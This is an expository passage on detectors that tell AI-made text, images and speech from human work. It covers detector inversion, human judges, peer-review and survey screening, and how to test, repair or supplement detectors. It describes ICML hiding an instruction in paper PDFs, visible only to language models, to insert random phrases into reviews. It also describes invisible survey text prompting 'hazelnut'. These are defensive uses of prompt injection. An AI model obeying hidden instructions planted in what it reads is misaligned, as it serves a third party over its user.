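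In their ordinary writing, though, the newest models are still easy to recognise. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written each one. It was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including texts from two models released after it, but for only 20% of texts from the other eight developers. Most of the open models' texts that it attributed to Claude showed few of Claude's distinctive traits, so it had probably not recognised the model and guessed a company it knew. Two recent open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, were exceptions. Opus 5.5 and two other detectors attributed at least 89% of these two models' texts to Claude, and all three noted the same dry wit in them as in Claude's own writing. Desai and colleagues think this fits reports that some developers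 train their models on Claude's output. If so, the habits that detectors look for are spreading between models.

It is much harder to find out whether people are adopting the style. Among the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Karr and colleagues left unaltered, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. Neither flagged any from a decade earlier. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. The people who wrote the flagged abstracts may have used a language model, or they may have picked up its phrasing from their reading. Huang and colleagues face the same ambiguity in mathematics papers, where their own detector flagged 23% of prose passages and 18% of proofs from August 2026, up from almost none before 2023. AI use is the simpler explanation for such a fast rise, but a detector score can't rule out imitation.

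The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that the Pangram detector is leading some writers to change how they write. If they avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot, human text will become easier to tell from machine text, at least until developers train models on the new writing.

The standard tests would be slow to reveal an inversion caused by changes in human writing, because their human examples are old texts. Researchers use old texts because, as Huang and colleagues point out, nobody can guarantee that text put online since 2022 is entirely human. A detector could start flagging many people who write in the new style and still have a false-alarm rate of zero on novels and abstracts from before ChatGPT. Desai and colleagues did include 1,000 recent news articles, but they had to rely on Pangram's own verdicts to decide which were human, so they couldn't detect Pangram's false alarms. Measuring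 those would require new writing done under supervision, such as exam essays.

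## People as judges of what is human

When people doubt a software detector's verdict, they usually ask a person to judge instead. Researchers can test human judges the same way they test software, by counting how often the judges flag machine-made and genuine items. Human judges do sometimes invert, flagging genuine items more often than machine-made ones. The two clearest examples come from text chats and one type of generated face, and higher quality doesn't explain either well.

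### The Turing test

In the three-party version of Alan Turing's test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* with university students and paid online participants, allowing five minutes for each pair of conversations. In some rounds, they instructed the model to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who uses slang.

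Each round pairs one person with one machine, so the judges' AUROC is the share of rounds in which they picked the person.

| Machine | Judges picked the machine as human | Judges' AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 0.64 |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 0.77 |
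| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 0.79 |

The judges were clearly inverted on GPT-4.5 with the persona, but their result for Llama was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The students did a little better than the online participants, picking GPT-4.5 as the human in 69% of rounds, compared with 76%. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the 2026 journal version, suggests that the students shared campus knowledge they could ask about. It also describes a replication with 15-minute conversations, in which models could still pass.

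GPT-4.5 has the same abilities with and without the persona, so greater ability can't explain the inversion. Bergen attributes the models' wins to humanlike mistakes. Judges mentioned typos, style and gaps in knowledge when they explained their choices. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program, did about as well as GPT-4o, which would be strange if judges took ability as a sign of a human.

The judges therefore resemble the reversed toy detector, which flags high quality and inverts on rougher output. The comparison is limited, because casual typing isn't bad writing in a chat. The persona mainly made GPT-4.5 write the way judges expected a stranger online to write, and it evidently met that expectation better than many of the real people did.

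Most people who come across a chatbot online only read its conversations with others. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave transcripts of Turing tests to human readers and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both the readers and the models were less accurate than judges who had asked the questions themselves, and their overall accuracy was below chance. Below-chance accuracy alone doesn't establish an inversion, since it also depends on how many transcripts came from machines and how readily the readers answered "human". But the readers and both models judged the best-performing GPT-4 witness to be human more often than the actual people, which is an inversion for that witness. Singling out the best performer probably exaggerates its lead somewhat.

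### Generated faces

In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues found the best-known inversion in images. They reanalysed an experiment by Nightingale and Farid that used faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator. They then showed the White faces from that experiment to 124 new participants. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues looked for the same effect in a racially mixed set of faces from Adobe Firefly, a newer, diffusion-based generator.

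| Test | AI faces judged human | Real faces judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, White faces | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Nightingale and Farid, other faces | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Miller and colleagues, White faces | 65.9% | 51.1% |
| Ivory and colleagues, mixed faces | 43% | 74% |

In Miller and colleagues' study, participants judged White StyleGAN2 faces to be human more often than they did real White faces. If their impressions of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, as in the toy model, this result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.36.

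To find out why, Miller and colleagues had another 610 people rate the faces on 14 attributes without telling them that some were generated. These raters found the AI faces better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones, and participants in the first experiment had tended to take all three as signs of a real person. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, and Miller and colleagues argue that the generator therefore produces White faces close to the average.

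This is the closest evidence from human judgement for the claim that detectors invert on better-than-human work, but the attributes don't form a single scale of quality. The AI faces were also more attractive and more symmetrical, and participants correctly treated both as evidence of AI. Image quality ratings also differed between the two groups, but participants made no measurable use of this difference. People were misled mostly by how typical the faces looked.

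Whenever an inversion is severe, a good detector is possible. Here, a classifier that used only the 14 average ratings separated AI faces from real ones with 94% accuracy. The participants could see the relevant differences but misinterpreted them. Those who made the most errors on AI faces were also the most confident.

The effect hasn't carried over to newer generators. The judgements of Firefly's faces imply an AUROC of about 0.73, and participants rated those faces as slightly more distinctive than real ones, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues saw with StyleGAN2. That fits Miller and colleagues' explanation, but the mix of ethnicities also differed between the studies, and the original effect appeared only for White faces.

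*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which 1,664 people saw portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 along with real photographs from the same collection that the StyleGAN2 studies had used. Average accuracy was 85%, which is far from an inversion. Two thirds of the image pool was AI-made, however, so always answering "AI" would have scored about 67% if the trials followed the pool. Participants most often said they had looked for a painting-like appearance or odd texture, or had gone by intuition, and the phone users who relied on these cues were more accurate. People seem to have learned to read one kind of polish, which these generators produced, as a sign of AI.

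### Real photographs that look generated

Photographs submitted in a consumer dispute or an insurance claim are usually less flattering than portraits, and people often mistake the flaws in real ones for a machine's errors. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 genuine photographs of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, deliberately including blurred and badly framed ones. They had six recent generators recreate each scene and asked 136 people without forensic training to judge ten real and ten generated images each.

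The participants flagged 65% of the generated images and 36% of the real ones. They flagged 51% of the real receipts. People who rejected a real receipt pointed to creases, blurred patches or a warped outline, which are normal on thin printed paper. The toy detector makes the same mistake when it flags everything below a certain quality.

However, the participants also caught 71% of the generated receipts, one of the highest rates for any category. With damaged electronics, they flagged fewer real images (31%) and fewer generated ones (57%). Under the normal assumption, the AUROC is about 0.64 for receipts and 0.68 for damaged electronics, so people were almost equally good at telling real from generated images in both categories but were more suspicious of receipts.

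Detection rates varied far more between generators, from 93% for Qwen-Image-Plus to 48.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Image. Participants flagged 36% of real images as generated, so if they had been guessing, they would have flagged about 36% of generated images too. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the baseline instead, and so call the lowest rates indistinguishable from chance. With roughly 200 judgements per generator, the gap between 36% and 48.5% is probably real, and it implies an AUROC of about 0.59. People were therefore weak at detecting images from the best generator, but their judgements were not inverted.

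Four general-purpose AI models that judged the same images never flagged a real one as AI-generated, but on average they flagged only 6% of the images made by Gemini 3 Pro Image.

### Voices

The results for speech are similar. People have grown more suspicious of real recordings, but their judgments have not inverted. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged single clips, half of them genuine and the rest from 138 synthesis and voice-conversion systems. They compared the results with a 2021 version of the same game.

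| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips flagged | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips flagged | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Accuracy of a trained detector | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The figures suggest that listeners have become both more sceptical and worse at hearing the signs of synthesis, although Müller and Choong conclude that they have only become more sceptical. If listeners had only lowered their threshold for calling a clip fake, they should have caught more fakes, about 80% assuming normality. But the implied AUROC fell from about 0.80 to 0.74. For commercial systems, whose clips listeners flagged as fake only 61% of the time, it was about 0.68.

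The genuine clips also changed. Two of the three collections that supplied them in 2026 came out after the first game, and one of those two, In-the-Wild, contains recordings of public figures in uncontrolled conditions. Some of the extra false alarms may therefore come from the different recordings rather than a change in the listeners.

Another reason false alarms might rise as generators improve is that better fakes can apparently make human recordings seem less real to people. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of listeners. One group heard them mixed with clones of real speakers, and the other with generic AI voices, which were less convincing. According to Ivory and colleagues, the human recordings seemed less real to the group that heard the clones. Most software detectors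 score each clip separately, so better fakes can't change their score for an old recording.

Lavan and colleagues also removed background noise, breaths and long silences from both the human and the AI clips, so the clones couldn't gain an advantage by sounding cleaner. The clones sounded about as real as the people, but not more so. When Ivory and colleagues reused these clips with 172 listeners, accuracy was 54%, slightly but reliably above chance. Nobody seems to have tested clones this good with the AI voices left clean and the human recordings left noisy. The closest test is Baroudi and colleagues' comparison of meeting recordings with Qwen3-TTS clones, in which listeners took the clone for the real voice in at most 36% of rounds.

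In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people listened to 20 clips and marked any stretch that sounded artificial. They marked 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech and 3.6% of the authentic speech, measured in windows of a fifth of a second. Their judgments weren't inverted, since they marked synthetic speech more than twice as often as authentic speech. The study reports detection below chance, which is misleading. The 8.3% is far below 50% only because listeners marked very little speech of either kind.

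The listeners' combined verdicts show the same thing. Erscoi and Kinnunen counted a clip as fully synthetic only if the marks covered more than 70% of it. By that standard, all five synthetic clips came out as only partly synthetic, while four of the five authentic clips came out as authentic.

Listeners also rated the quality of each clip, on properties such as clarity, expressiveness and how mechanical the voice sounded. Authentic speech scored more than a point higher than synthetic speech on a five-point scale. Flagging low-rated clips as synthetic might have worked better than using the listeners' own judgments of authenticity, although five clips of each kind are too few to establish that. This is the same rule the toy detector originally used, applied to generators that people still rate below human speakers.

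### Forensic voice examiners

In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three experts in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases. Among other material, each examiner judged 32 sentences in Czech, their working language. Of these, 16 were genuine and 16 came from voice clones made in 2024 with the commercial service ElevenLabs.

| | Genuine sentences flagged | ElevenLabs sentences flagged |
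|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Examiner B | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The examiners failed in opposite ways, but neither one's judgements were inverted, since both flagged a larger share of the clones than of the genuine speech. They may have heard much the same differences but used different thresholds for calling speech synthetic. Neither was highly certain about any wrong answer. Across all the Czech material they made 46 errors, 44 of them with low certainty, so a court that heard only "genuine" or "synthetic" would miss the most useful part of their judgement, which is how certain they were.

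Examiner A then analysed the Czech recordings with ordinary casework tools. The software compares a disputed recording with a known recording of the speaker and returns a likelihood ratio, where values above 1 favour the same speaker. The four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four complete ElevenLabs clones scored 14.9 and 32.7, both higher than one of the genuine recordings. Examiner A didn't flag either clone, despite instructions to consider synthesis. The software measures how well two voices match, and cloning systems are designed to produce a close match.

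## Using AI-or-human classifiers in oversight

Conferences have rejected papers because software indicated that a language model wrote them, and survey researchers screen participants in the same way. An error harms a particular person, who may have no way to show that the detector was wrong.

### Peer review

AI peer reviews are already better than most people's. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that, on every measure they could construct, AI reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid experts. An editor who takes a weak review as a sign of AI will therefore mostly suspect reviews written by people.

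The leading commercial detectors don't make this mistake, but they have trouble enforcing a common rule. Many conferences let reviewers use a language model to polish a review but not to write it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can enforce this rule. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models polish them, expand their main points, or write new reviews of the same papers. For polishing, the models received only the human review and instructions to preserve its content. The researchers discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

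The table shows the share of reviews that each detector flagged. The easy set comes from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the hard set from five mostly newer models with more varied prompts.

| Detector | AI-written, easy set | AI-written, hard set | Polished, hard set | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 100% | 97.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 96.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 72.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
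| Log-likelihood | 97.8% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 51.1% | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

None of the detectors inverts. The three training-free detectors miss many more reviews in the hard set, but rates at a single threshold don't show whether their ranking also got worse.

The false alarms on polished reviews are the main problem, because those reviewers followed the rule. Their risk of being flagged depends on which model they used. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished with GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished with Qwen-3-30B. Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate could mean 75 wrongful accusations.

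Pangram also labelled reviews "AI" rather than "mixed" in 93% of cases where a model had expanded a person's own points. Saha and colleagues therefore doubt Pangram Labs' claim that 21% of the reviews at another conference, ICLR 2026, were fully AI-generated. Under a complete ban on language models, reviewers could no longer be wrongly accused over permitted polishing, because polishing would also break the rules. But Pangram classified 75% of the polished reviews as human, so it would miss most violations of that kind.

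The position-paper track of NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, and enforced this with Pangram. The organisers rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions. They rejected a paper if Pangram flagged at least 90% of its passages of about 100 words. A lower share was enough when there was other evidence, such as an author's declaration of having used no AI.

The organisers had first run Pangram on 159 papers from a conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and it did not flag half or more of the text in any of them. They also tried various uses of AI on ten passages, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses. Zero flags in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, so this second test is weak evidence. Requiring flags across most of a paper protects authors much better than judging a single passage. However, Saha and colleagues warn that one author's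 style could cause errors throughout a paper.

ICML, another machine-learning conference, needed to check whether reviewers who had promised not to use AI had kept their promise. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers put a hidden instruction in each paper's PDF instead of using generic text detectors. The instruction, visible only to a language model, was to include in the review two phrases that software had picked at random from a list of 170,000. A person then checked every match.

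This method identified 795 reviews by 506 people, and ICML rejected 497 papers linked to them. A reviewer is extremely unlikely to use both phrases by chance, whatever the review's quality, so better AI reviews can't invert this test. It covers only reviews by models that read the marked file, and in the organisers' trials most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time. Nihar Shah, who helped devise the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, is also an author of the polishing study.

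### Surveys and crowd work

Survey researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", to catch bots and careless participants. Like the toy detector, these checks flag poor performance. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, say that language models answer them arguably better than people do, so those who fail may now be mostly human. In an abstract reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood says more broadly that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a person.

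Some researchers still treat coherence as reassuring. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two participants each failed one of three attention checks. The researchers kept them after checking their answers, which were coherent and complete. The automated AI detector of Prolific, a recruitment platform, hadn't flagged the answers either.

Nobody knows how common AI answers are. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They also cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a paid summarising task, which resembles the labelling work that AI developers buy. In a reply to Westwood, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings about AI answers overstate the danger to surveys, though one author works for Prolific and another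 has advised it.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI can distort a study. In partial mediation, a participant uses a language model for part of a task, such as translation or wording. In full delegation, an AI agent completes the whole study. In spillover, which can affect a study even if nobody used AI, people change their behaviour because they expect AI to be involved, for instance by avoiding phrases that sound like a chatbot.

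In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues recorded copying and pasting on a page with an open question, and 45% of participants did one or both. Some of the answers obviously came from a language model, but people also copy text for other reasons. For the main study, the researchers blocked copying and pasting and added several checks.

| Check | Participants who failed |
|---|---|
| Tick-box test for bots | 0.2% |
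| Automatic score for human-like browsing (below 0.7) | 2.7% |
| Invisible text prompting the word "hazelnut" | 1.6% |
| Attempt to copy or paste | 4.7% |

The checks barely agreed with one another. Of the 16 participants who wrote "hazelnut", only two had a low browsing score. A few others passed these checks but gave identical nonsensical answers. Rilla and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and it couldn't be much more, since they didn't know who had used AI.

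In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) knew which answers were human, because they tested detectors on human answers to three surveys from before 2020 and on answers that language models wrote to the same questions. RADAR, a trained text detector, had an AUROC of 0.25 on a survey of PhD students and 0.39 on one about social media, but 0.62 on one about mental health. A researcher who used it on the PhD survey would have removed mostly genuine answers. This inversion probably comes from RADAR's training, since the same three models wrote the AI answers for every survey and simple log-likelihood reached 0.90 on the PhD survey. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that RADAR's training texts were too unlike short survey answers.

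Detection was much harder when an AI agent imitated a particular respondent through a whole survey. The best existing detector in each setting averaged an AUROC of only 0.61 and caught 12% of the AI respondents at a 5% false-alarm rate.

### What a flag is worth

Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of items that are AI-made. By Bayes' rule,

P(AI-made | flagged) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

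P(AI-made | not flagged) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

For the toy detector and the new generator, d is 4% and f is 16%, or 3.6% and 15.9% before rounding. The table gives the probability that an item is AI-made after each verdict.

| Share AI-made | Old generator, flagged | Old generator, not flagged | New generator, flagged | New generator, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
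| 50% | 84% | 16% | 18% | 53% |
| 90% | 98% | 63% | 67% | 91% |

With the new generator, a flag is evidence that a person made the item. If half the items are AI-made, a flagged item has an 18% chance of being AI-made, compared with 53% for an unflagged one.

Suppose a developer uses this detector to remove AI text from 1,000 training documents, half of them written by AI. It removes 79 human documents and 18 AI ones, so the AI share of the remaining documents rises to 53%. The filter also discards the clumsiest human writing, which may include text in dialects or informal styles that the developer wanted to keep.

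The same error can distort human baselines, the scores that evaluators collect from people to compare with an AI system's. Suppose people's answers average 4.0 for quality, the new generator's average 4.4, and half the supposedly human answers come from the generator. The mixed answers then average 4.2. Removing the answers flagged as AI raises the average to 4.3, because most of the flagged answers are poor human work. The generator's lead over people then appears to be 0.1 instead of 0.4.

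Most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when the detector isn't inverted, if few of the texts it checks are AI-written. Pangram caught about 98% of the fully AI-written reviews in the polishing study and flagged 3.1% of the polished ones. If 1% of a conference's reviews were AI-written and reviewers had polished all the rest, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. If 10% were AI-written, more than three quarters of the flags would be correct.

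### Who is harmed, and why the error goes unseen

A rule that flags poor work can catch people who write in a second language. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, the researcher Litman reports that survey answers that looked bot-written came from people abroad who knew little or no English and were answering for money. A researcher may have good reason to exclude these respondents even though they are human.

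A detector that treats careful answers as a sign of AI may mistake conscientious people for machines. Wang and colleagues built one that rates survey respondents as more machine-like if they answer many optional questions, avoid very short answers and stay on topic. It works better than existing text detectors overall, with an average AUROC of 0.75, but people who take a survey seriously may do all of these things.

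Punishment can also affect people who did nothing wrong, such as an ICML reviewer's co-authors, whose paper was rejected. Rilla and colleagues warn that genuine participants may lose trust in research if screening repeatedly misclassifies them, and may then put less effort into their answers. If so, a detector that flags poor work would flag them even more often.

These errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the true labels. Xu and Malkin could count only suspected AI use, and they paid every participant regardless. An inverted detector's flag rate can even fall as AI use rises. The toy detector flags 16% of items when people make all of them, 10% when the new generator makes half, and 4% when it makes all of them. An overseer watching this rate would conclude that AI use was falling. Reading the flagged items might not reveal the mistake, because they would be poor, as an overseer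 who associates AI with poor work would expect.

### Testing a detector before use

An overseer can find these errors only by testing the classifier on items of known origin. Human items should come from before language models were common or from supervised work, and AI items should come from the models people currently use. A reasonable test has six steps.

1. **Check the score direction for each generator.** Calculate a separate AUROC for each one. With 100 human and 100 AI items, the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.04, so an AUROC of 0.45 could be chance, but 0.35 could not.
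2. **Compare human and AI items of equal quality.** Pair items with similar ratings and calculate the AUROC again. The toy detector would fall to 0.5, because quality is its only cue. A detector that still separates the pairs must be using something else.
3. **Raise and lower quality in both classes.** Record how the scores move as well as the error rates, since both classes may shift together. Use more than one method of improvement, such as a human editor as well as a language model.
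4. **Use several collections of human work.** Pair every generator with every collection, as in the cross-testing of speech detectors. Include second-language writers, accomplished writers and any AI-assisted work that the rules permit.
5. **Report the detection rate at a low, fixed false-alarm rate.** Set the threshold on one group of human items and test it on another. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human items without a single flag.
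6. **Repeat the test whenever a major new model comes out.** Fast-DetectGPT went from catching every AI review in the easy set of the polishing study to missing more than a quarter in the hard set.

### Repairing a detector

A detector that fails this test may need anything from a new threshold to complete retraining. A neural detector converts each item into a representation, a list of numbers that its final layer combines into a score. Developers can use labelled items from the new setting to test the threshold, then the final layer, then the representation, starting with the part that takes the least work to fix.

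Developers first move only the detector's threshold and measure the errors on items they didn't use to choose it. If most of the errors disappear, the ranking was sound. If not, they keep the representation fixed and refit the final layer's weights. If this greatly reduces the errors, the representation still contains the necessary information, but the old weights used it badly. If many errors remain, the representation has probably lost the information, and the developers have to retrain the network. Refitting can correct an inversion, which moving the threshold can't, but the new weights may then fail on older generators, as a score with its sign flipped does.

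In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) used 100 images from the test data to adjust the thresholds of nine image detectors. On GenImage, this raised the detector RINE's average accuracy from 82% to 98%.

They also tried choosing the threshold without labels, by finding a balance point among the scores. This worked nearly as well for RINE, but it lowered the accuracy of an older detector, CNNSpot, from 50% to 38% on images from BigGAN. If half the test images were real, CNNSpot flagged real images as generated 24 percentage points more often than it flagged generated ones. Its scores were evidently inverted over at least part of their range. Choosing the threshold with labels kept accuracy at 49%.

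Detectors can also allow for the quality of each item. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, developed a method for images that circulate online in many copies, some of them badly compressed. The method finds the copies, runs a detector on each and estimates each copy's quality, q. It replaces the detector's score l with

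l̂ = (l − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − (l − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²) + log(σ₀/σ₁),

and adds up the results. Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of real images' scores at quality q, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same for generated images.

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging −2 for clean real images and 2 for clean generated ones. A score of 1 then gives a log-likelihood ratio of 4, which is strong evidence that the image was generated. If degraded copies average −0.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2, the same score gives a log-likelihood ratio of only 0.25.

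Compared with a plain average of the copies' scores, this method raised average accuracy across six detectors from 73% to 82% on artificially degraded images, and from 63% to 70% on viral images from the web. One detector, CO-SPY, got slightly worse on the viral images. The method needs labelled images to fit the formula and works best when many copies exist. It also treats the copies as independent evidence, which they aren't. Guillaro and colleagues use "quality" to mean freedom from damage such as compression, not realism or appeal. The formula could in principle correct an inversion, since it takes the score direction from the labelled images, but it would need examples from the generator that causes the inversion.

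Another option is to abstain when the score is close to the threshold. This reduces errors if the ranking is right, though someone else must decide the remaining cases. If the detector is inverted, abstaining makes it worse. With half the items again from the new generator, if the toy detector flags only items with a quality below 3.0 instead of 3.5, the share of correct flags falls from 18% to 10%.

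### Provenance records

A provenance record shows how an item was made, so its reliability doesn't depend on the item's quality. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes C2PA, the main standard for such records in images, audio and video. A camera or program records a file's origin and edits, signs these details cryptographically and attaches them to the file. Any later change to the details breaks the signature. Its authors work at Microsoft, which co-founded the organisation behind the standard. They say that a valid record doesn't prove the content is true, and that its value depends on trust in whoever signed it.

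The records have large gaps. Ordinary cameras and recorders that work offline can't provide high-confidence records unless they have secure hardware. Much genuine media has no record, and Young and colleagues worry that people will come to distrust it as a result. Harmful output from open-source models won't have one either, so a missing record is poor evidence of whether media is genuine or AI-generated. For this reason, Young and colleagues still see a role for detectors, but they warn that people will trust the best detectors most, which makes those detectors' remaining errors especially damaging.

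Text is harder to cover, because C2PA works only in formats that can store the record, such as PDF and Office files. Drafts can serve the same purpose. For 123 borderline papers, NeurIPS asked for a version history that included the text before and after AI editing, along with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. It would reject papers without such a history or equivalent evidence. This approach addresses who did the thinking, but it requires authors to have saved their drafts before they knew they would need them.
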